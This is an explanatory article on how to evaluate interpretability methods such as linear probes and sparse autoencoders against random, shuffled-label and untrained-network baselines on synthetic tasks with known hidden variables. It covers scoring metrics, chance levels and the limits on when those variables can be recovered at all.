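# Testing interpretability methods against simple baselines on synthetic tasks with known latent variables

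## Why interpretability methods need tasks with a known answer

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what a neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. People design the training procedure, but training sets the network's internal numbers, often billions of them. Researchers have therefore built methods that search a trained network for things a person can understand, such as a stored concept or an intermediate step in a calculation. These methods are hard to test on an ordinary network because nobody knows what they should find. One remedy is a synthetic task, in which the experimenter generates data from a rule with hidden quantities, then checks whether the method finds those quantities and whether a much simpler procedure also finds them.

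A latent variable is a hidden quantity that helps generate the data but does not appear in it. Suppose an experimenter has two coins, a fair one and one that lands heads nine times in ten, and a hidden switch occasionally changes which coin she flips. She records the flips and trains a network to predict the next one from those before it. The switch's position is the latent variable. Because she also logs the position without showing it to the network, she has a ground truth, a known answer against which she can score any method meant to recover the position from the network.

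### Activations, features and superposition

For each input, every layer of a network computes a vector of numbers, the activation, which one can picture as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has entries. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, define a feature broadly, as any geometric structure in that space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. Most methods assume the simplest such structure, a direction. An activation $x$ is then a weighted sum of feature directions,

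$$x = \sum_j a_j f_j,$$

where $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is its strength on this input, which is zero for most features most of the time. A network represents a latent variable, in the loose sense common in the field, when somebody can recover the variable's value from the activations. In the coin network there might be a direction along which activations lie further out while the biased coin is in play.

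A neuron (one entry of the activation vector) often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the network harder to interpret. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than the activation has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and when each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

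Features that share dimensions interfere, so reading one also picks up a little of its neighbours. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case small enough to check by hand. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means that the first is on, and a negative $h$ means that the second is. The code fails only when both are on, because they cancel and $h$ is 0, the same as when both are off. If each feature is on with probability $p$, independently of the other, reading the features from the sign of $h$ leaves a share $p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance unexplained, or about 5% when $p$ is 0.05. A purely linear reading of $h$ never explains more than half the variance, however rare the features are. A low score from a linear method therefore does not show that the information is missing.

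Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. Neurons can have mixed responses for other reasons, and some representations do not seem to be directions. This matters for testing because generating artificial activations from the sum above builds the method's main assumption into the data.

### The methods under test

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regressor that a researcher trains on labeled activations to predict a variable. For the coin network, she would collect activations from many sequences, label each one with the coin in use, fit the classifier, and measure its accuracy on new sequences. The procedure takes little compute and is easy to understand, but the researcher has to know beforehand which variable to look for.

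A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns in training. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues explain in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an encoder turns the activation $x$ into a long, mostly empty vector $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

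$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. One column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one dictionary direction, and the matching entry of $z$ is its activity; together they make up an SAE unit. Training minimises the average, over many activations, of

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

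The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total activity of all the units, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. Penalising the number of active units would match the aim better, but that number changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. Researchers also usually hold the decoder's columns to unit length, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every entry of $z$ and lengthening the columns to compensate. The penalty also weakens units that should be strongly active. Some newer designs drop it and keep only the $k$ largest entries of $z$.

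On small language models, SAEs have produced units that respond to DNA sequences or to legal terminology. On the coin network, we would hope for a unit that is active only while the biased coin is in use. But the loss does not include the true directions $f_j$. Korznikov and colleagues describe it as a premise of the method that a good, sparse reconstruction will align the learned directions with the true ones.

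Attribution methods score each part of the input by its influence on the output. For example, a saliency map for an image classifier uses the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel to estimate how much a small change in that pixel would affect the output. In the coin network, such a method would score every earlier flip, and the recent flips would probably get the large scores. Researchers can score internal components in the same way, often as a first step towards finding a circuit, the subset of components and connections that carries out a given task.

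Patching intervenes in the computation by replacing an internal value in one run of the network with the corresponding value from a run on another input. The researcher then checks what changes. If copying an activation from a biased-coin sequence into a fair-coin run shifts the prediction towards heads, that activation affects the output. A null result is harder to interpret, because the network may have a second pathway that does the same job and takes over when the first one fails.

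### Explanations that nobody can mark

A researcher might train an SAE on a language model and find a unit that seems to respond to apologies. The description fits the examples she looks at. But a second SAE, trained from a different random start, may well give a different dictionary, and she has no list of the model's real features to check them against. People can judge whether an explanation makes sense to them, but it can make sense without being true of the network. Barez and colleagues complain that current practice rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones, and that many papers never compare their method with an obvious alternative.

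*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which attribution methods, probes, SAEs and circuit searches gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found, using the standard analysis of the time, brain regions that appeared to respond to emotional situations. The paper adds a small demonstration in which a probe on an untrained language model predicted the sentiment of film-review sentences with some accuracy. The probe could do this because random weights still preserve a good deal of information about which words a sentence contains, and those words indicate its sentiment.

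In these cases the network had learned nothing, so they can only test for false alarms. Testing whether a method finds a mechanism that does exist requires a system whose mechanism we fully understand.

### The microprocessor test

Neuroscience faced this difficulty earlier, and one of its best-known tests used a computer chip that engineers understand at every level. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) analysed a simulated MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, as neuroscientists analyse brains. The simulation reproduced each of the chip's 3,510 transistors, and three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, served as its "behaviours".

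They first damaged the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Damage to any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and damage to any of 186 others stopped exactly one. Those 186 belong to simple general-purpose parts such as adders, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a Donkey Kong transistor. They then examined tuning, a standard way to study what a cell responds to. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five shown in the paper has any direct connection with that brightness. They also used a statistical method that infers influence from whether one signal's past helps to predict another. It got some of the chip's connections right and others wrong. It correctly found that the registers, the chip's small internal stores, affect the accumulator, but for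 Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

In their most successful analysis, Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some of the six closely followed the chip's clock and the line that switches between reading and writing memory. The chip does use these variables, but six signals and 25 candidates make 150 possible pairs, and Jonas and Kording don't report how good the best match would be by chance.

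None of the analyses gave any sign of how the chip's computation is organised. The chip fetches an instruction, a decoder turns it into control signals, and those signals make an arithmetic unit combine the contents of registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Electrical engineering students learn this in an introductory course.

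The experiment itself may explain some of the failure. The games only booted, nobody played them, and Jonas and Kording think that damaging transistors would have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They also judged "understanding" by eye, without a score. Even so, the same kind of analysis produced both true and false findings, which looked equally credible, and only prior knowledge of the chip could distinguish them. Jonas and Kording recommend that neuroscientists try their methods on systems like this chip before trusting them on brains.

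### Data variable, used variable, reported variable

Engineers designed the chip, so they know what it uses, but an experimenter who trains a network on synthetic data knows only what went into the data. The coin network might track the switch, or it might just count the heads among the last ten flips, which is a decent guide to the switch and may be good enough for prediction. A probe trained on the experimenter's log of the switch would probably score well in both cases.

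The switch generated the data, but the network uses some variable of its own, perhaps the count. The variable the method reports may match either of these or neither.

The appendix of *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example in which a probe finds information that the network's output doesn't depend on. A tiny network adds three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$. Its three internal units hold $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$, and its output copies the middle one. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. Patching the first unit from 5 to 11 leaves the output at 9, because neither outer unit feeds into it. Yet a probe reads $i+j$ perfectly from the first unit and $k$ perfectly from the third, which wrongly suggests that the network adds $i$ and $j$ and then adds $k$ to the result.

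Trained networks show the same gap. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and visual puzzles. Linear probes could read many task variables from the networks' internal states, yet removing the directions the probes found did about as much damage as removing random ones. Activations can also influence the answer when a probe reads little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations for image patches containing objects influenced the answer, although a probe could read the count from them only weakly. In the final layers, a probe read the count accurately from the activations for these patches, but they had no influence on the answer.

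Researchers have known about this problem for some time. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces an explicit test of it to amnesic probing, which deletes from the activations whatever a probe can read and then measures the change in behaviour. How well a probe could read a variable did not reliably indicate how much the variable mattered for the task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that probes should be used only to suggest hypotheses, which interventions or other methods must then confirm.

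The results of synthetic tests can therefore be hard to interpret. If a method fails to find the planted variable, the method may be at fault, or the network may never have learned the variable. If it succeeds, it may have found something that was obvious in the input and that the network doesn't use. An experimenter can reduce this ambiguity by forcing a network to run a chosen algorithm, or by generating activations directly without a network. But these artificial systems may not resemble the ones people care about, so every design has at least one of the two problems.

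Any such study therefore has to establish both whether the method found the planted variable and whether something simpler would have found it too. If counting recent heads, without looking inside the network, identifies the coin as well as the probe does, then the probe's accuracy is no evidence about what the network has learned.

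## How to build a fair test: the task, the score and the baselines

A comparison between a probe and a simple count of recent heads is only as good as the experimenter's earlier decisions about which latent variable to plant, how well to hide it and what to compare.

### Planting the variables

One system often allows several correct lists of latent variables. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit with a resistor. One can measure the resistor's temperature, resistance, current and voltage separately. But the temperature fixes the resistance, and the voltage is the current times the resistance, so only two of the four can vary freely. A method that returns temperature and current has captured everything, yet it would get half marks if scored against all four. None of the standard scores the paper examined could detect a redundancy like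 the voltage, which depends on two other variables at once. Experimenters can avoid the problem by planting only variables that no formula connects, or at least by noting which ones follow from the rest.

The experimenter next decides what will make the variables hard to find. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a generator of artificial activations for testing SAEs. Its standard setting packs 16,384 features into 768 dimensions, so a feature's direction has, on average, a cosine of about 0.15 with the direction it overlaps most. The most common features are active on about 40% of inputs and the rarest on one in 2,000. To correlate the features, the generator draws one number per feature from a correlated normal distribution and switches on each feature whose number passes a threshold set to give that feature its intended frequency. Some features also have a parent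 feature and stay off unless it is on, as "golden retriever" depends on "dog". She can vary each of these properties separately to find out which one makes a method fail.

Noisy observations also limit what anyone can recover. In the coin task, a head is 1.8 times as likely from the biased coin as from the fair one, and a tail is five times as likely from the fair one. Five heads in a row therefore multiply the odds on the biased coin by about 19, and a single tail then divides them by five. An ideal observer, who knows both coins and how often the switch moves, can update the odds this way after every flip and will still sometimes be wrong about which coin is in use. The network receives the same flips, so it cannot do better. A method that agrees with the log of the switch as often as the ideal observer does has therefore recovered as much as the flips allow.

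Before examining the network's internals, the experimenter should check that it learned the task by comparing its predictions with the ideal observer's. She should also compare them with those of any shortcut it might have learned, on sequences where the shortcut and the ideal observer disagree. For example, a network that counts heads over ten flips makes the same prediction after five tails then five heads as it does after five heads then five tails. A network that tracks the switch gives heads a much higher probability when the heads come last.

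The same check applies when the experimenter plants a cause in the prompts of an existing language model. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, ran multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence in which "a domain expert" names a wrong option. Adding the sentence made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The models chose it about 22% of the time without the sentence, so looking only at their answers with the sentence would have overstated its effect.

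### Splitting the data, fixing the comparison, repeating the run

Any choice a researcher makes by looking at data can overfit those data. This applies to training a probe and, less obviously, to picking the layer with the best score or searching thousands of SAE units for the one that best follows the switch. In each case, she has to score the result on data she didn't use to make the choice.

Eftekharizadeh split the questions into three parts: one for building the method, one for settling the remaining choices, and one for the final analysis, read only once. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where a direction fitted to the cue predicted it best, which avoids choosing a layer because the intervention happens to work there. Eftekharizadeh also wrote down the rule for success before opening the final part. The direction under test needed an effect distinguishable from zero, and a meaningless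 direction had to reproduce less than half of that effect, even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that share. The meaningless direction's own effect also had to be close to zero. The threshold of one half is arbitrary, but setting it in advance meant that nobody could change it after seeing the results.

A difference in score between a method and a baseline means little unless it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same method, so experiments have to be repeated. The repeats have to vary the data sample, the initial weights of the network and the initial weights of the method. Fitting twenty SAEs to one coin network shows how much SAEs vary, but not how much coin networks do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five seeds for each sparsity setting. Korznikov and colleagues ran most of their comparisons on language models once, and three times at one chosen sparsity.

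### Four scores

Explained variance measures how well an SAE reconstructs activations:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert_2^2}.$$

Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average activation scores 0. Like the SAE's training loss, this score is computed without the true directions, so a researcher can use it on a real model, but it is only indirect evidence that the SAE has recovered those directions.

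Best-match cosine does use the true directions. For each true feature $f_i$, one takes the learned direction $d_j$ that lies closest to it:

$$r_i = \max_j \frac{f_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert f_i \rVert\,\lVert d_j \rVert}.$$

A common summary of these values is the number of features with a cosine above some threshold, such as 0.8. The weakness of this count is that the same learned direction may be the closest match for several features and be counted for each one.

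The matched cosine score (MCC) prevents this by allowing each learned direction only one partner. With $N$ true and $L$ learned directions, all of unit length,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)} \sum_{(i,j)\in M} \lvert f_i \cdot d_j \rvert,$$

where $M$ is the one-to-one pairing with the largest total. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds that pairing without trying them all. The abbreviation originally stood for "mean correlation coefficient". *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces it to work by Hyvärinen and Morioka in 2016, which correlated the values of the true signals with the values of their estimates. Both versions are in use under the same three letters. The cosine version compares directions, while the correlation version compares values across a set of inputs, and they can disagree about the same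 method.

A direction may be right while the unit attached to it fires at the wrong times. To test the timing, one treats an SAE unit as a detector for its best-matching feature. Precision is the share of the unit's firings that occur while the feature is active, and recall is the share of the feature's active inputs on which the unit fires. F1 combines them so that neither can make up for a very low value of the other:

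$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

### What chance alone can score

All four scores can look respectable when a method has found nothing, and how respectable depends on the task. A plane is the easiest case to work out. Let the two true directions be the horizontal and vertical axes, and let a "method" return two perpendicular directions at a random angle. If the pair is tilted by $\theta$ from the nearest axes, with $\theta$ between 0 and 45 degrees, both matched cosines equal $\cos\theta$. The average over all tilts is

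$$\frac{4}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi/4} \cos\theta \, d\theta = \frac{2\sqrt{2}}{\pi} \approx 0.90.$$

A random pair of perpendicular directions in the plane, chosen without looking at the data, has an average MCC of 0.90, and no perpendicular pair can score below 0.71. If the two random directions need not be perpendicular, the average is about 0.81. Every perpendicular pair also reconstructs every point in the plane, so its explained variance is 1 at any angle.

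Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, can get the lowest possible score in the same plane. If the two variables are equally strong and positively correlated, the data vary most along the diagonal where both variables rise together, and the second component is perpendicular to it. Each component is then 45 degrees from both axes, so the MCC is $\cos 45° \approx 0.71$. This happens however weak the correlation is, provided there are enough data to detect it. A researcher who compared her method only with PCA could report 0.85 against 0.71 as a success, although random directions would have scored higher than both.

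Random directions match true features less closely in high-dimensional spaces. Korznikov and colleagues test SAEs on artificial activations with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one there is close to normally distributed around 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. The largest of 3,200 such draws is typically about three and a half standard deviations above 0, so the best match for any true feature in a dictionary of 3,200 random directions will have a cosine of about 0.35. With only 100 random directions, it would be about 0.25. A random direction in this space will almost never pass a threshold of 0.8, whereas a single random line in the plane passes it 41% of the time.

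A direction with a cosine of 0.35 to a feature may still help with reconstruction, because it can reproduce $0.35^2$, or about 12%, of the feature's squared length, compared with 1% on average for a random direction. Several directions with similar cosines can together reproduce much more, even though none of them is close to any planted feature.

The correlation version of MCC has the same problem, with samples in place of dimensions, because a correlation over $n$ samples is the cosine between two centred lists of $n$ numbers. Joshi and colleagues scored random numbers unrelated to the planted variables and report an MCC of 0.83 with half as many units as samples. Their formula for noise, roughly $\sqrt{2\log m / n}$ for $m$ units and $n$ samples, gives much lower scores at ordinary sizes, about 0.36 for 25 units and 50 samples and 0.11 for 500 units and 1,000 samples. The 0.83 therefore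 probably reflects a very small sample. The ratio of units to samples is one half in all these cases, so it doesn't determine the chance level. Joshi and colleagues advise distrusting MCC once the ratio passes 0.1, but their other recommendation, to score random numbers the same way and report the result, is safer.

Correlation among the planted variables raises this version of the score as well. If a unit's value is the sum of two variables with equal variance, it correlates with each at 0.71 when they are independent. When the two variables correlate with each other at 0.8, the unit correlates with each at 0.95, though it separates them no better. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) avoids this problem by choosing the best unit for each concept on training data and measuring the correlation on a test set in which the concepts vary independently. Using separate test data also removes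 most of the inflation from chance correlations when picking the best of many units.

MCC can also be high when a method omits features, because it averages over the units when there are fewer units than features. Joshi and colleagues could discard nine of ten planted variables and still score 1.0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 units for their benchmark's 16,384 features, because real SAEs probably have fewer units than there are features. At that size, MCC leaves at least 12,288 features out of the average.

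The chance level for F1 depends on how common the feature is. A unit that fires on every input has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the feature's frequency $p$, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. That is 0.67 for a coin in use half the time, 0.57 for a feature active on 40% of inputs, and 0.001 for one active on one input in 2,000. Plain accuracy is misleading for rare features, since a unit that never fires has an accuracy of 99.95% on the last of these.

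### Baselines and the explanations they rule out

Each baseline tests one way in which a good score could arise without the method having found what it claims to have found.

| Rival explanation for a good score | Baseline | In the coin task |
|---|---|---|
| Chance: one of many directions fits by luck | Random directions, as many as the method has | The best of an equal number of random directions |
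| The fitting procedure can fit anything | Shuffled labels | A probe trained on switch logs swapped between sequences |
| The architecture carries the input along | An untrained network | The same probe on a network with random weights |
| The data show the variable openly | Raw inputs or recent tokens | A classifier given the last ten flips |
| General statistics of the activations are enough | Principal components or clustering | The first principal component |
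| The behaviour gives the variable away | Black-box prediction | A guess from the network's predicted chance of heads |

Passing one of these comparisons is little evidence that a method would pass the others. For example, a classifier given only the last ten flips would easily pass the shuffled-label test, even though it has no access to the network.

Black-box prediction is a strong baseline in the coin task because anyone who knows the two coins can work out the network's whole estimate of the switch from its output. If the network gives probability $b$ to the biased coin being in use for the next flip, its predicted chance of heads should be $0.5 + 0.4b$, so a prediction of 0.7 means that $b$ is one half. A probe can't add anything to this. To test a white-box method properly, the experimenter has to include hidden information that can't be worked out from the next output, such as two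 settings of the switch that give the same odds on the next flip but different odds later on.

Researchers can also randomise parts of the method instead of the network. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, freeze some of an SAE's weights at random values.

### Control tasks

The best-known negative control for probes comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Using ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on its context, Hewitt and Liang asked whether a probe that predicts a word's part of speech reads it from the activations or learns the task itself. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, with roughly the real frequencies, and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a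 probe can get them right only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. The best possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the second could have learned almost any labeling of the vocabulary. ELMo's layers also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0), perhaps because the word's identity is easier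 to decode from the first.

Later work found faults in the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task fixes one tag per word, whereas a real word such as "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best way to solve the control task is to memorise each word's tag and ignore context, so it imitates the real task poorly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity was misleading. Its probe, which extracts the tags by prompting the model, scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the discrepancy to the assumption that random labels can't be present in the activations. Since each label depends only on the word, activations that identify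 the word contain most of what a probe needs.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to somebody who already has the activations. This takes more bits when the probe has to memorise, so the researcher doesn't need to tune the probe for selectivity.

Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to show that the activations encode the property. That seems too strong if "encode" means that the network worked out the property itself. A vector that recorded only a word's spelling would help a probe predict real parts of speech, through endings such as "-ly", but would help much less with randomly assigned ones. Selectivity indicates the probe's capacity to memorise, so a researcher still needs to compare the result with a probe on an untrained network or the raw input to judge what the model contributed.

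Control tasks work best when they target a specific shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when patched in. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps position as useful as before but removes any other link between a state and its label. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a successful state above a failed one. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other,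 so they detected something beyond position.

### The Dead Salmons test

A control task gives a difference between two scores but no way to decide whether the difference is large. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes an ordinary hypothesis test, usable with any method that produces a score. The researcher first chooses a test statistic $T$, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out data or the faithfulness of a circuit, and computes its value $T_{\text{obs}}$ on the trained network. She then creates $B$ null models, which keep the architecture but lack the mechanism she is looking for. The simplest are copies with fresh random weights. She runs the whole method again on each copy, including any fitting, and gets $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The p-value is

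$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

If a probe reads the switch from the trained coin network with 85% accuracy and 3 of 100 untrained copies do at least as well, then $\hat{p} = 4/101$, or about 0.04. The one added to both the numerator and the denominator counts the trained network as another draw, which it would be under the null hypothesis. This keeps the p-value above zero and the false-alarm rate no higher than the chosen level, for any number of copies. With $B$ copies, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.048 for 20 copies and 0.0099 for 100. A researcher who tests twelve layers and uses the simplest correction for multiple tests needs a p-value of at most $0.05/12$ for each layer, which takes at least 239 copies.

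The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 randomised networks. On the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, clearly beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on random copies. On parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed the test. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produce in Pythia-160m, a small language model. Here the null models kept the trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) and randomised everything after them. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and probes after all the random layers still explained about 38%. Probes on the trained network's final layers beat the null models by about 25 standard deviations of the null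 scores. But the embeddings alone had already beaten guessing by about 100 standard deviations, so the model adds much less geographical structure than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

Failing the test doesn't mean that the information is absent, since random layers pass on much of what the inputs contain.

Other null models are useful for testing different claims. Randomising a single block of layers tests whether that block contributes anything. Partially trained copies can show when in training a structure appeared. Randomly rotating the activations scrambles the individual neurons, so it is useful for testing claims about particular neurons. It doesn't change the accuracy a linear probe can achieve, because the probe's weights can rotate to match. Shuffling the labels gives a standard permutation test.

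The paper says that no dead-salmon findings can remain once the null models have fully random weights, but at a threshold of 0.05, one in twenty should still pass. Beating random weights is also a weak test, as the paper admits, since a trained coin network that only counts heads would pass it.

### Random directions of the right shape

When a claim concerns a direction, the natural null is a random direction, but a uniformly random one may be too weak because activations vary far more along some directions than others. Suppose the activations have 100 dimensions and one direction accounts for half of the variance. A uniformly random direction will have, on average, 1% of its squared length along that dominant direction, so reading or editing activations along the random direction will mostly involve dimensions in which they vary little. A covariance-matched random direction corrects for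 this. The researcher estimates the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations, draws a vector $g$ from the normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$, and divides it by its length. In the same example, the resulting direction has on average about a third of its squared length along the dominant one. It is weighted towards the dimensions in which the activations vary most but contains no information about the variable under test.

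Even the covariance-matched null can be too easy to beat. Eftekharizadeh tested whether a model draws on the planted expert opinion again when it later explains its answer. The experiment fitted directions that separate prompts naming different options, erased them from the activations, and measured how far the start of the explanation shifted. In the model with the largest effect, erasing these cue directions shifted the explanation more than erasing covariance-matched ones for all three seeds. But directions fitted in the same way to shuffled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. The shuffled-label directions still came from real differences between prompts with different cues, so they presumably pointed into the part of the activation space where cues matter, whichever option a cue named. For a claim about one specific variable, the shuffled-label null is the relevant comparison,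 because it tests whether any direction produced by this fitting procedure would have a similar effect, while the covariance-matched null tests this only for directions typical of the activations.

Giving two directions the same length doesn't make the interventions equal either. Erasing a direction $v$ from an activation $h$ removes the component $h \cdot v$, which may be large for one direction and tiny for another. Eftekharizadeh recorded the size of every edit. In a fourth model, one result passed the test fixed in advance, but it is open to doubt because the edits for the real and null directions differed in size.

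### Ceilings and equal terms

Besides baselines, which set the score a method must beat, a test can include a ceiling, which shows how much there was to find. A linear probe trained on the planted labels is a convenient ceiling for an SAE, which is trained without them. On SynthSAEBench, labeled probes reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, while the best SAEs peaked at about 0.88. The two averages cover slightly different sets of features, because each SAE unit counts towards whichever feature it matches best, but the gap still shows that the activations contain information that the SAEs miss. Because the probe is trained on labels, treating it as a competitor to the SAE is fair only when SAEs are recommended for a job where labels are available.

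An oracle is a stronger ceiling than a linear probe because it is given the planted rule itself, either the true feature directions or both coins and the switching rate. A linear probe can score lower, as it would on the two features that share a single number.

Equal data means that the method and the baseline are given the same activations and the same labels. Even if an SAE is trained without labels, the researcher uses labels when searching its units for the one that best matches the switch, so the baseline should get the same search over the same number of directions. For a black-box baseline, the equivalent is the same number of queries to the model.

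A fair test also requires tuning the method and the baseline equally, which is easier to get wrong. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer of their second probe from 1,000 units to 10, its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6 points and its accuracy fell by only 0.1. A researcher who tunes her own method this carefully but runs the baseline on default settings can produce a gap of that size even if her method is no better. Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs and their partly random baselines identical starting weights, data order and settings. This removes many accidental differences, but settings chosen for a full SAE may not suit a partly frozen one. A tie under those conditions is strong evidence against the method, but a narrow win might disappear once somebody tuned the baseline.

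Shuffled-label controls need the same care. If the procedure includes tuning, the researcher should retune on the shuffled labels, because a setting chosen for the real labels may work poorly on shuffled ones and make the control look weaker than it is.

Experimenters should also report how much compute each method and baseline used. Training one SAE on SynthSAEBench takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single high-end processor, and each SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a language model took about 12 hours. If a baseline ties with a method using a thousandth of the compute, the baseline is the better tool for that task. If the method wins narrowly after far more training, the experimenter should give the baseline the same amount of compute before concluding that the method is better.

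## Theory: when latent variables can be recovered at all

No method can recover a planted variable if the data would look the same without it. Suppose the experimenter with the two coins resets the hidden switch at random before every flip, choosing each coin half the time. Heads then comes up with probability $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.7$, independently on every flip. A single coin with a 0.7 probability of heads would produce any given sequence just as often, so the flips cannot show that there are two coins. In the original task the switch moves only occasionally, so heads come in clusters, which reveal that there is a second coin.

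Latent variables are identifiable when no other set of variables, with its own rule for turning them into data, would produce the same distribution of data. If another set would, a method that uses only the data cannot determine which set is correct, however much data there is. This limit applies to SAEs and other methods that learn without labels, but not to linear probes, because their labels already specify the variable.

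### Why Gaussian variables can be rotated

Take two independent variables $z_1$ and $z_2$, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi} \exp\left(-\frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2}{2}\right),$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now define

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Since $u_1^2 + u_2^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2$, the new pair has the same density, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent standard normal variables. A rotation or reflection $Q$ turns $z$ into $u = Qz$, so activations that an experimenter generates as $x = Az$ could equally have been generated as $x = AQ^{\top}u$. A method that returned $u$ would fit the data perfectly but have a correlation of only 0.71 with each planted variable. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) traces this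 problem to factor analysis, where statisticians have called it "factor rotation" for decades.

The one exception is when the Gaussian variables have different variances and the mixing only rotates them. The data then form an ellipse instead of a circle, and principal component analysis can find its axes, as *σ-PCA* (2023) explains.

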